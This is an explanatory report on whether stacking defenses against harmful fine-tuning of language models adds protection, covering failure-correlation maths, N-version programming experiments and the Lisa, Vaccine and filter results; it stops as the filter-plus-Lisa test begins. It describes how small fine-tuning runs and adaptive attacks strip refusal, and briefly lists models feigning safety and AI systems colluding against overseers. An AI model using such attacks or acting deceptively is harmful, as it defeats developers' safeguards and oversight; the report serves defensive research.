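# When combining defenses against harmful fine-tuning adds protection

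## What harmful fine-tuning is and where defenses can be placed

Harmful fine-tuning is further training, deliberate or accidental, that makes a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests. A company that releases or hosts a model can harden it in advance, screen the data or restrain the training, or test and repair the model afterward. Developers are also told to combine these protections. In its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI describes its own safety tests and tells customers to run their own evaluations as well. Its *Safety best practices* page advises adding moderation and human oversight.

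A second defense adds protection by stopping attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two defenses each let through one attack in ten. Together they would let through one in a hundred if each catches nine in ten of the attacks that the other misses, but still one in ten if both miss the same attacks. A developer can't work out the combined rate from each defense's separate score.

### Why a little training can undo safety training

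A language model first learns from a very large body of text, some of it harmful. Its developer then adds safety training, mostly by showing the model harmful requests paired with refusals or by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on examples of one job, such as sorting support tickets or writing in a house style. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and sees improvements with 50 to 100 examples.

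Roughly that much harmful data also removes refusal. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained six open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on a hundred harmful examples each. The models refused at least 91% of harmful test prompts before the training and at most 6% afterward.

The usual explanation is that safety training is shallow. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, that it relies on a small fraction of the network's neurons, and that a single direction in the model's internal activity can control refusal. The harmful knowledge from the original text remains, so a few examples of compliance are enough to bring it back, and the effect spreads beyond those examples. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues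 (2024) tracked Llama 2, an older model, through harmful fine-tuning. As the model learned the harmful examples in its data, it also got better at predicting harmful answers it had never seen.

Ordinary forgetting probably plays some part, since any new training can weaken old skills, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) concludes that it does not fully explain the loss of refusal. The paper reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples quickly weakened and displaced the internal structure behind refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta.

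Fine-tuning on harmless data can do similar damage. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples. The share of harmful test prompts that got an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Choosing the harmless examples whose training effect least resembled that of harmful data only lowered Llama's share to 52.7%. A filter that looks for harmful examples can't prevent this damage, because such a dataset contains none.

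In these models, the harmless training seems to override refusal rather than erase it. Guo and colleagues found that the signal toward refusal still builds up inside the model, but the signal toward compliance now builds up earlier and becomes stronger. After the 100-example run, ten safety examples were enough to bring the unsafe rate back to zero.

The risk depends heavily on the training settings, so whoever chooses them already controls part of it. The 75.4% figure comes from training that updates all of the model's parameters. LoRA uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the unsafe rate at 2.4%, but the rate rose to 44.8% with 5,000 examples. Huang and colleagues, who used LoRA and a low learning rate (small steps in each update), saw hardly any loss of safety from harmless data.

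### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data, and the provider runs the training and keeps the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. The customer uses the fine-tuned model through the provider's service. According to Huang and colleagues, the customer controls only the data, while the provider controls the training method and its settings and may filter or change the data. Some customers upload harmful data on purpose, and others upload it by accident because they didn't check what they collected. Huang and colleagues consider accidents more common.

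The provider could in principle repeat its full safety training after every job. Huang and colleagues explain why providers usually do not: it costs too much to do for each customer, and it may damage the skill the customer paid for.

With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can train them further on their own machines. The developer can apply defenses only before release, because it never sees the later training data, cannot control the training settings and cannot test the resulting model.

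Some services fall in between. Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, runs training on its own hardware, but customers write the training loop and work on open-weight models. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) promises that data and loop "stay under your control". A defense that changes the training procedure has no obvious place in such a service, but the host stores the resulting models, so it could still test them.

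The balance between these settings is shifting. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new jobs from all others on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Defenses that need the provider to run the training are therefore losing one of the best-known services where they could be used. Meanwhile, Tinker added more than 20 open-weight models in its first year.

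### Before, during and after training

Researchers sort defenses by when they act. An alignment-stage defense changes the model before release or before the customer's training, so that later harmful training has less effect. A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the customer's data or the training run. A post-hoc defense repairs, tests or filters after the training.

| Stage | What the defender sees | What the defender can change | Does it survive the release of weights? |
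|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The original model and the defender's own refusal and harmful examples, but no customer data | The model's weights, ahead of time | Yes, since the change is in the weights, though others can keep training against it |
| Fine-tuning | The customer's data and the training run | Which examples stay in and how the training updates the weights | No, because someone else runs the training |
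| Post-hoc | The finished model and its answers | The finished weights, whether the model goes into service, and which answers reach users | No, because whoever holds the weights can leave it out |

Vaccine and Booster are alignment-stage defenses. Lisa and filters on the customer's data work at the fine-tuning stage, and Antidote is a post-hoc repair. Developers can also filter a model's pretraining data. Huang and colleagues count this as a separate, earlier stage, but this report treats it like an alignment-stage defense because the developer finishes it before any customer fine-tunes the model and its effect stays in the weights.

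Each stage has its own weakness. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Antibody* that a provider needs to do alignment-stage hardening only once, but the result is static and may fail when a customer's job uses many training steps or a high learning rate. They argue that post-hoc defenses give the provider more control, because other defenses may work only under certain training settings.

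Data filters check exactly what the customer sent, but they make mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model that passed 7.71% of harmful examples as harmless and removed 3.64% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a file with 130 harmful examples would contain about ten after filtering, and ten undiluted examples were enough to damage refusal in the *RefusalGuard* experiment. This is a good reason to add a second defense after the filter, but it does not show that any particular one would cope with the ten remaining examples.

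Large hosts already check for harmful fine-tuning at more than one stage. Microsoft automatically checks training data when a customer imports it, and rejects the file if it finds, for example, violent or hateful content. After training, it simulates a conversation with the model and looks for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI tests finished models on 13 safety categories, each with its own pass mark, and blocks a model that falls below the mark in any category. Neither company could impose such checks on someone training an open-weight model on their own hardware.

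### What the experiments measure

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the measurements. A travel agency uploads a dataset of 1,000 records. Of these, 950 are messages from its clients, each labeled with the department that should answer it. The other 50 are exchanges from a public forum in which someone asks for harmful help and gets it. The *harmful share* of this dataset, the fraction of records that are harmful, is 5%.

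The provider trains a model on the file and then tests it on 1,000 new harmful prompts. A separate grading model flags 240 of the answers as harmful, so the *harmful score*, the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that the grader flags, is 24. The provider also tests the model on 500 client messages that were not in the file. The model picks the right department for 450, so its *fine-tune accuracy*, or accuracy on the customer's task, is 90%.

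The provider repeats the training with the fifty forum exchanges replaced by ordinary client messages, and the grader still flags 140 answers. This gives a *starting level* of 14, the harmful score a model has when its fine-tuning data contains nothing harmful. Only ten of the 24 points came from the harmful examples.

How good a defense looks depends heavily on the starting level. If a defense lowers the harmful score of the agency's model from 24 to 15, it cuts the score by a little over a third, but it removes nine of the ten points that the harmful data added. A second defense can then lower the score by only one more point, unless it also lowers the starting level. A small gain from a second defense may therefore mean that the two overlap, or just that there was little left to gain.

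Real experiments have the same shape. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 1,000 examples, mainly grade-school math problems, with no defense in place:

| Harmful share | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.1 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 21.0 | 64.7% |
| 10% | 27.6 | 64.7% |
| 20% | 28.0 | 65.1% |

The harmful score nearly doubled, while accuracy on the math problems changed by only two or three points. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes that a provider who checks only task performance will miss the loss of safety. Liu and colleagues' defense lowered the score to 5.5 even with no harmful data in the file, so a defense can also reduce the starting score.

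Harmful scores from different papers are hard to compare. Some researchers count every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure, while others use a grading model to classify the content as safe or unsafe. Lee and colleagues applied both methods to some 91,000 answers and got different results for about a tenth of them. In most of those cases, the answer contained no recognizable refusal, but the grading model classified it as safe. Test data also varies. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) looked at 24 defenses in *SafeTuneBed* and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other defense shared. The clearest evidence on combining defenses therefore comes from experiments that test each defense alone and the combination under the same conditions.

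### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A defense's score also depends on whether the attacker can react to it. In a *fixed attack*, the experimenter sets the harmful data and the training in advance. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker chooses them after seeing the defense. The travel agency's accident resembles a fixed attack, since nobody picked those forum posts with a defense in mind.

Lee and colleagues tested a defense that locks part of the network during training. It requires control of the training run, so it suits a hosted service. When 5% of the training data was harmful, Llama-3.1-8B learned its task and still refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. An experimenter who stopped at 5% would have reported a success. That conclusion would hold for a customer who included a few harmful records by accident, but not for a deliberate attacker, who can upload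 a larger share.

The same study found a similar pattern with a post-hoc repair, which restored refusal on four models after a short, standard attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair, and an attacker who trained with it in mind defeated it.

The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks is even larger when defenses are combined. A test with a fixed attack measures how often two defenses happen to miss the same data, but an adaptive attacker searches for data that both miss. A pair that lets through one attack in a hundred on a fixed test may therefore let through far more from an adaptive attacker.

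## How independent failures combine, and the software experiment that tested independence

Two defenses fail independently if the second is no more likely to miss an attack when the first has missed it. The *failure correlation*, ρ, measures how far two defenses depart from independence. A short formula converts ρ into the share of attacks that get past both.

### A formula for joint failure

Let f₁ be the share of attacks that the first defense misses, and f₂ the share that the second misses. For each attack, give a defense a 1 if it misses and a 0 if it doesn't. The product of the two numbers is 1 only when both defenses miss, so the average product is the probability that both fail. The covariance is this average minus the product of the separate averages, which is P(both fail) − f₁f₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(f₁(1−f₁)) and √(f₂(1−f₂)), gives ρ. Solving for the joint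 failure rate gives:

P(both fail) = f₁f₂ + ρ√(f₁(1−f₁)f₂(1−f₂))

When f₁ and f₂ are both 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09.

| ρ | Probability that both fail | Share of the first defense's misses that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0% |

A correlation of 0.3 nearly quadruples the number of attacks that get through. The second defense still stops almost two thirds of the attacks the first one misses.

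Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) use this formula in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* to measure correlations between language-model safeguards, and point out two limits. First, the formula applies only when both defenses face the same input, which isn't the case if they run in sequence and the first one alters the input. Second, ρ can reach 1 only if both defenses fail equally often, so it can be moderate even when every attack that beats the stronger defense also beats the weaker one. For example, if one defense misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 20%, ρ can't exceed about 0.67.

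### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310 already used a two-version design, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Predictions of very high reliability for such systems assumed that the versions would fail independently.

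Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California, each wrote a small anti-missile program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out shared faults.

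Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 results with those of a trusted reference program and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

Each version was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight failed together on two inputs.

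In some pairs, one version failed on every input that the other failed on. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them, so using version 20 as a backup for version 8 would have prevented no failures. Yet ρ for this pair is only about 0.59, because version 20 also failed on 613 other inputs. That is the highest ρ possible with such unequal failure rates.

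About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one programmer tested whether the angle between them was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. One version failed 231 times because of this mistake. Another failed 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

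Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults, and they cited their own experiment, in which only one pair among 82 faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not measure joint failure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested for it on 20 programs from four universities. The group used a development process close to UCLA's and also found that the failures were not independent.

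The critics also said that the student programs were poor and that the task was too small for them to differ much. The quality objection is weak, since the versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. Knight and Leveson conceded that the task was small by industrial standards, but so was UCLA's. They had kept their specification short to let the programmers choose the algorithms, while UCLA's 64-page document prescribed many of them.

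The use of students is a stronger objection, and Knight and Leveson called it the real problem with all of these experiments, including their own. They noted, though, that their most experienced programmer also made mistakes that others shared. They limited their conclusion to the one program they studied, and the NASA result is the best reason to think the conclusion holds more widely.

Redundancy greatly improved reliability in the experiment, but by much less than independence predicts. A single version failed on average on about one input in 1,400. Groups of three with a majority vote failed on about one in 25,000, whereas independent failures would have given about one in a million. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so an average gain doesn't guarantee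 a gain for any particular combination.

People are reconsidering N-version programming now that language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

### Why separate work still leads to joint failure

The students in Virginia and California could have written programs that failed on the same inputs without copying from each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such shared failures can arise just because some inputs are harder than others.

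Their model gives every input x a difficulty, θ(x). This is the proportion of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on that input. Now take two versions at random, from programmers who have never met. On any one input, their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

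P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. So in any realistic task, separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts. If the first version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second version is more likely to fail too.

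The same reasoning applies to defenses. Suppose 10% of attacks are hard and defeat each defense 90% of the time, while the rest do so about 1.1% of the time.

- Each defense fails on 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.011 of attacks, or 10% overall.
- Both fail on 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.011² of attacks, or about 8.1%.

That is eight times the 1% expected under independence, and it corresponds to a ρ of about 0.79. The hard attacks alone produce this correlation, so it would appear even if the two defenses came from different companies and shared no code.

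In this example, improving the second defense helps mainly if the improvement is on the hard attacks. If the developer made it perfect on the easy attacks, its own failure rate would fall from 10% to 9%, but the joint rate would stay at 8.1%. Halving its failures on the hard attacks would cut the joint rate to about 4.1%. A developer who judges the second defense by its overall failure rate could easily work on the wrong attacks.

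In engineering, a *common cause* is a single condition that makes several components fail at once. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for the other as well. In the extreme case, a tenth of operating conditions stop every pump of that type and the rest stop none, so the second pump adds no protection.

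Littlewood also calculates how common causes of failure affect a system that needs two of its three components to work. For the system to fail less than one time in a thousand, each component can fail at most 1.8% of the time if failures are independent, but only about 0.5% of the time under realistic assumptions about common causes.

In harmful fine-tuning, a high learning rate is a plausible common cause of failure. Nguyen and colleagues warned that it can defeat alignment-stage hardening. If the second defense also works only when each training step is small, raising the learning rate could defeat both.

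### Defenses with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both versions come from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each input then has two difficulties, one for method A and one for method B, and the covariance of the two takes the place of the variance:

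P(both fail) = average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B + covariance

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than independence predicts.

Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common. Defense A misses 19% of the first kind and 1% of the second, and defense B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall, as in the earlier example. If their failures are independent within each kind, both defenses miss 0.19 × 0.01, or 0.19%, of attacks. That is about a fifth of the 1% predicted by overall independence and less than a fortieth of the 8.1% for the pair with shared hard attacks.

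There is little evidence that designers achieve this in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment, and a negative one in a study of errors that researchers planted in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the planted-error case rather contrived.

They also warn against choosing a method only because it is different. If method B is much less reliable than method A, it may still fail on many of the inputs that defeat A, and two versions built with A could then be the better pair. Defenses similarly need to differ in which attacks they miss. A data filter and a restraint on the training run work very differently, so they may miss different attacks, but only testing both on the same attacks can confirm it.

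### When an adversary picks the attack

All these averages depend on how common each kind of attack is, which an adversary can change. In the example with shared hard attacks, a randomly chosen attack gets past both defenses 8.1% of the time. An adversary who knows which attacks are hard to stop will use only those, and will get past both defenses with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Against one defense the probability would be 0.9, so the second defense lowers this adversary's chance of success by only a tenth.

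The pair with different weak points gives much more protection. An adversary facing only defense A would use the first kind of attack and succeed 19% of the time. Against both defenses, neither kind succeeds more than 0.19% of the time. This assumes the adversary has only those two kinds of attack, but someone who studies the pair may find a third that both defenses miss.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the software models to computer security, using network intrusion detection programs as their main example. They argue that probability applies even to deliberate attacks, despite objections from some security specialists, because the defender doesn't know which attack will come next. Because attackers control the mix of attacks, Littlewood and Strigini want tests to report results separately for each type of attack. They also recommend making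 each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others.

Separate results by type also put an upper limit on how often a pair of defenses fails, even if nobody has tested them together. For any type of attack, the two can't both fail more often than the better one fails alone. In the example with different weak points, the better defense for each type misses 1% of attacks, so the pair misses at most 1%. In the example with shared hard attacks, the limit for the hard type is 90%, which is too high to be reassuring.

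The extra work a second layer makes for an attacker depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini compare two ways of breaking into several servers. If each server has its own strong password, the attacker must repeat the work for each one, but if they all run software with the same hidden flaw, breaking into the rest takes hardly any extra effort. A host that used the same moderation model to screen the training data and to test the finished model would have a similar shared flaw, because content that the moderation model wrongly passes could get through both checks.

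### Predicting a combined harmful score

Papers on harmful fine-tuning usually report harmful scores rather than a list of the attacks that defeated each defense. A reader can still compare the scores with a *multiplicative prediction*, the result to expect if each defense removed the same fraction of harm whether or not the other was present:

predicted combined score = score with A × score with B ÷ score with neither

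Suppose the harmful score is 40 with no defense, 20 with A and 10 with B. Defense A leaves half of the harm and B leaves a quarter, so together they should leave an eighth, a score of 5. A measured score of 9 would mean A adds very little once B is in place. A score of 2 would mean the two work better together than their separate results suggest.

This calculation has the same form as the formula for independent failures, but it uses harmful scores, which describe one model after one training run, instead of the probability that an attack succeeds. A model with a score of 10 still gives a harmful answer to one harmful prompt in ten, and many attackers would call that a success. The scores also don't measure how often the same training file would defeat both defenses, so nobody can work out ρ from them.

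The defenses may also interact. If both alter the model's weights, the second works on a model that the first has already changed. A combined score that matches the prediction is therefore only weak evidence that the defenses fail independently.

The starting level can also distort the comparison. The travel agency's model had a harmful score of 24, of which 14 points were there without any harmful data. Suppose defense A lowers the score to 15 and defense B lowers it to 16. The multiplicative prediction is 15 × 16 ÷ 24, or 10, which is below the starting level of 14. If neither defense affects the starting level, the pair cannot reach 10.

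The alternative is to count only the ten points that the harmful data added. A leaves one of them and B leaves two, so together they should leave 0.2, for a predicted score of 14.2. A measured score of 14 would suggest serious overlap under the first calculation but full success under the second. To find out which calculation is more suitable, the provider can run each defense on harmless data and check whether the score falls below 14.

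Low scores need extra caution. When the prediction is 1 and the measured score is 2, the combination leaves twice the expected harm, but the difference is one answer in a hundred. Random variation between training runs could easily account for it, and so could grading errors, since Lee and colleagues' two grading methods disagreed on about a tenth of answers.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

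Without measurements, researchers can still look for common causes of failure by reasoning about how each technique works. Dung and Mai (2026) did this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for methods of making AI systems behave safely, a broader group than defenses against harmful fine-tuning.

In the Swiss cheese model of accidents, each protection is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but they would protect no better than a single layer if their failures were perfectly correlated.

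Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions that might make a technique fail:

- *Cost*: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique.
- *Capability*: AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- *Deception*: models learn early in training to pretend to be safe.
- *Collusion*: AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- *Emergent misalignment*: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
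- *Evaluation*: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- *Generalization*: the model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

Their table matches these conditions to seven techniques:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Rewards answers that people prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization |
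| AI feedback | Another AI judges answers by written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a human picks the winner | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Changes the model's internal activity directly | Deception, generalization |
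| Iterated amplification | A human splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains them on the combined result | Cost, generalization |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current models, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, share five conditions, so combining them may add much less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering share only generalization, and Dung and Mai consider them a promising pair if developers can make them work together.

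Emergent misalignment is the condition most similar to harmful fine-tuning, because it also begins with further training on bad examples. Four of the seven techniques are vulnerable to it, including the three easiest to use.

An analysis like this can suggest which common causes to test for, even before anyone has built the combination, but it can't provide a failure correlation. An entry in the table means that the technique has a real chance of failing under that condition. The table doesn't show how often the condition arises or how likely the failure is. Two techniques that share five rare conditions might be safer together than two that share a single frequent one. A pair with no shared entries could also fail together for a reason that isn't in the table.

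The entries are matters of judgment, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. For example, they list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

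## Lisa combined with a data filter and with Vaccine

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran some of the earliest tests of combined defenses against harmful fine-tuning. In *Lisa*, they introduced a fine-tuning-stage defense and tested it with a data filter and, separately, with Vaccine, an alignment-stage defense that three of them had published a few months earlier. In both cases they also tested each defense alone.

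The experiments used Llama2-7B, a small open model from 2023, without Meta's safety training. The researchers did their own safety training with 10,000 examples of safe answers. The customer's task was to label sentences as positive or negative.

The Lisa researchers took nearly all their other material from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a large collection of questions and answers that human workers had labeled safe or unsafe. They used it for their safety examples, harmful training examples and test prompts, and their grader was a moderation model that Ji, Liu and colleagues had trained on those labels.

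The added safety training was fairly weak. Before any fine-tuning on customer data, the grader flagged 33.9% of the model's answers to harmful prompts.

### How Lisa works

Lisa splits the customer's training into two alternating phases. By default, the model trains on safety data for 100 steps, then on the customer's data for 900 steps, and the cycle repeats until training ends.

At that ratio, alternation alone lowered the harmful score only from 51.6 to 48.4 with a harmful share of 10%. Reversing the ratio, with 900 safety steps for every 100 customer steps, lowered the score to 37.3, but the provider then uses most of its computing on safety data. Huang and colleagues suspected that the weights drift too far during a long customer phase for a short safety phase to correct.

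They therefore added a proximal term, a penalty that grows with the distance from the last checkpoint:

Safety phase: minimize f(w) + (μ/2)‖w − c‖²

Customer phase: minimize h(w) + (μ/2)‖w − s‖²

Here w is the model's weights, f(w) is the error on the safety data, and h(w) is the error on the customer's data. The checkpoint c is the weights from the end of the last customer phase, s is the weights from the end of the last safety phase, and μ sets the strength of the penalty.

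In a test of different penalty strengths, the harmful score was 49.0 without the penalty, 40.9 at the default strength of 1, and 36.3 at a strength of 10. Accuracy on the customer's task fell from 95.4% to 95.1% and then 94.5%.

The penalty seems to provide most of the protection. When the researchers kept it but dropped the safety data, the harmful score at a 10% share fell to 32.3, lower than with the full method. Accuracy also fell, to 87.3%, because the model stayed too close to its original weights to learn the task well.

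The full method makes each job about 8% slower, a cost that the provider pays for every customer.

### How Vaccine works

Each layer of a language model turns its input into a set of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) found that harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations that safety examples produce, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. They think this shift breaks the safety training, because the activations may no longer carry the right information about the request.

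Vaccine prepares the model for such shifts by creating them on purpose during safety training. It looks for weights that keep the error on safety data low even under the worst shift of a limited size:

minimize over w the maximum of L(w, ε), for all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ r

L is the error on the safety data, ε is the shift added to the activations of all layers, and r is its largest allowed size. Each training step has three parts:

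1. The model processes a batch of safety examples, and the algorithm calculates which small change to the activations would increase the error fastest.
2. The algorithm scales that change to size r, adds it to the activations, and runs the same batch again.
3. It then updates the weights to reduce the error that remains under the shift.

The extra pass roughly doubles the time for safety training, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step on Llama2-7B, but the provider does this training only once. Random shifts worked much worse than worst-case ones. In one comparison, random shifts gave a harmful score of 56.0 and an accuracy of 73.8%, while worst-case shifts gave 49.0 and 93.6%.

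The size of the shift also matters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that Vaccine can fail if it is not tuned carefully.

The Vaccine paper included a small test of Vaccine combined with EWC, an older method against forgetting that penalizes distance from the safety-trained weights throughout the customer's training. On the sentence-labeling task, Vaccine alone had a harmful score of 48.2 and an accuracy of 93.8%. Adding EWC at moderate strength lowered these to 44.6 and 92.2%. At the highest strength, the harmful score fell to 43.0, but accuracy fell to 54.4%. The Vaccine model had scored 43.8 before it saw any customer data, so the strongest version of EWC mainly kept the model from learning. A low harmful score for a pair is therefore hard to interpret without its accuracy.

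### Vaccine and Lisa together

Huang and colleagues expected Vaccine and Lisa to complement each other because they act at different stages. They compared all four arrangements on files of 5,000 examples and measured these harmful scores:

| Harmful share | Neither | Vaccine | Lisa | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (starting level) | 34.6 | 26.6 | 34.9 | 27.9 |
| 5% | 49.1 | 48.5 | 36.6 | 30.3 |
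| 10% | 51.6 | 52.7 | 40.2 | 32.3 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 36.2 |
| 30% | 53.6 | 53.0 | 43.6 | 37.6 |

Lisa and Vaccine together had the lowest score whenever the file contained harmful data. When 10% of the data was harmful, Vaccine alone was no better than no defense, yet adding it to Lisa lowered the score by 7.9 points. The combined score was 32.3, well below the roughly 41 expected if the two defenses' effects multiplied. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 95.0% with neither defense to 94.3% with both.

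At first sight, then, a defense that fails on its own becomes useful in company. The top row suggests a simpler explanation. Models with Vaccine start about seven or eight points lower even when the file contains nothing harmful. Subtracting each arrangement's starting level leaves the rise that the harmful data caused:

| Harmful share | Neither | Vaccine | Lisa | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | 21.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
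| 10% | 17.0 | 26.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 17.9 | 26.9 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| 30% | 19.0 | 26.4 | 8.7 | 9.7 |

Lisa cuts the rise by more than half at every share of harmful data. Adding Vaccine to Lisa changes the rise by about a point at most, and makes it larger in three of the four rows. So of the 7.9 points that Vaccine seemed to add at a 10% share, 7.0 come from the safer start and 0.9 from extra resistance to the harmful data. With 1,000 test prompts, 0.9 points is nine answers, which chance could easily explain.

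Vaccine did add resistance in milder conditions. In its original test, with 1,000 examples and a 5% harmful share, the score rose by 0.4 points with Vaccine and by 4.0 without it. Vaccine no longer helped at a 20% share, where the score rose by 14.2 points with it and by 11.4 without it. The Lisa experiment used five times as many examples, and Vaccine weakens as the customer's training gets longer.

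### Other ways to read the starting levels

Without Lisa, scores level off a little above 50 whether or not the model had Vaccine. A model that starts lower therefore rises further, so the rise of 26.1 with Vaccine doesn't show that Vaccine made the model easier to corrupt.

A provider may also care more about the final score than about the rise. Ordinary training on a file with 5% harmful data cut Vaccine's head start from 8.0 points to 0.6. With Lisa, the head start was 7.0 points on harmless data and still 6.0 points when 30% of the data was harmful. On this reading, the second defense adds protection, because Lisa preserves a benefit that Vaccine alone mostly loses. On both readings, nearly all the resistance to harmful data comes from Lisa.

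A model can have a low starting level without having learned to refuse harmful questions. In the same experiment, a model with no safety training had a starting level of 24.1, lower than any of the four arrangements. Huang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their work on Vaccine and looked at the answers. The model without safety training had been trained on harmless files whose only answers were "positive" and "negative", and it had never learned to answer questions in full sentences. It replied to harmful questions with a single irrelevant word, which the grader counted as harmless.

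One-word customer data probably doesn't explain Vaccine's head start, or at least not most of it. The model with Vaccine scored 28.5 before any customer training, compared with 33.9 for the model with ordinary safety training, so customer data can't have caused that 5.4-point gap. The gap widened to 8.0 points after training on the harmless file, and some of the difference could come from unhelpfully short answers.

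The combination test also covered only one model and one easy task. Vaccine lowered accuracy much more on grade-school math with Mistral-7B, another small open model, where accuracy fell from 24.3% to 8.9%. A provider can't assume that the pair would lower accuracy as little on a harder task.

Later work supports the division of labor between the two defenses. Hossain and colleagues tested them separately with different graders. With a 30% harmful share added to a general instruction dataset, 18.6% of attacks succeeded against Lisa, compared with 38.5% against Vaccine and 38.5% with no defense. On harmless data, however, up to 39% of attacks succeeded with Lisa, compared with 12% to 25% for the others. Lisa seems to have raised the starting level of attack success there. Researchers have since paired Lisa with Booster, a newer alignment-stage defense.

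### A filter followed by Lisa

For the other combination, Huang and colleagues screened the customer's file with the BeaverTails moderation model and removed the examples it flagged as harmful. They then fine-tuned on the remaining examples, either in the ordinary way or with Lisa.

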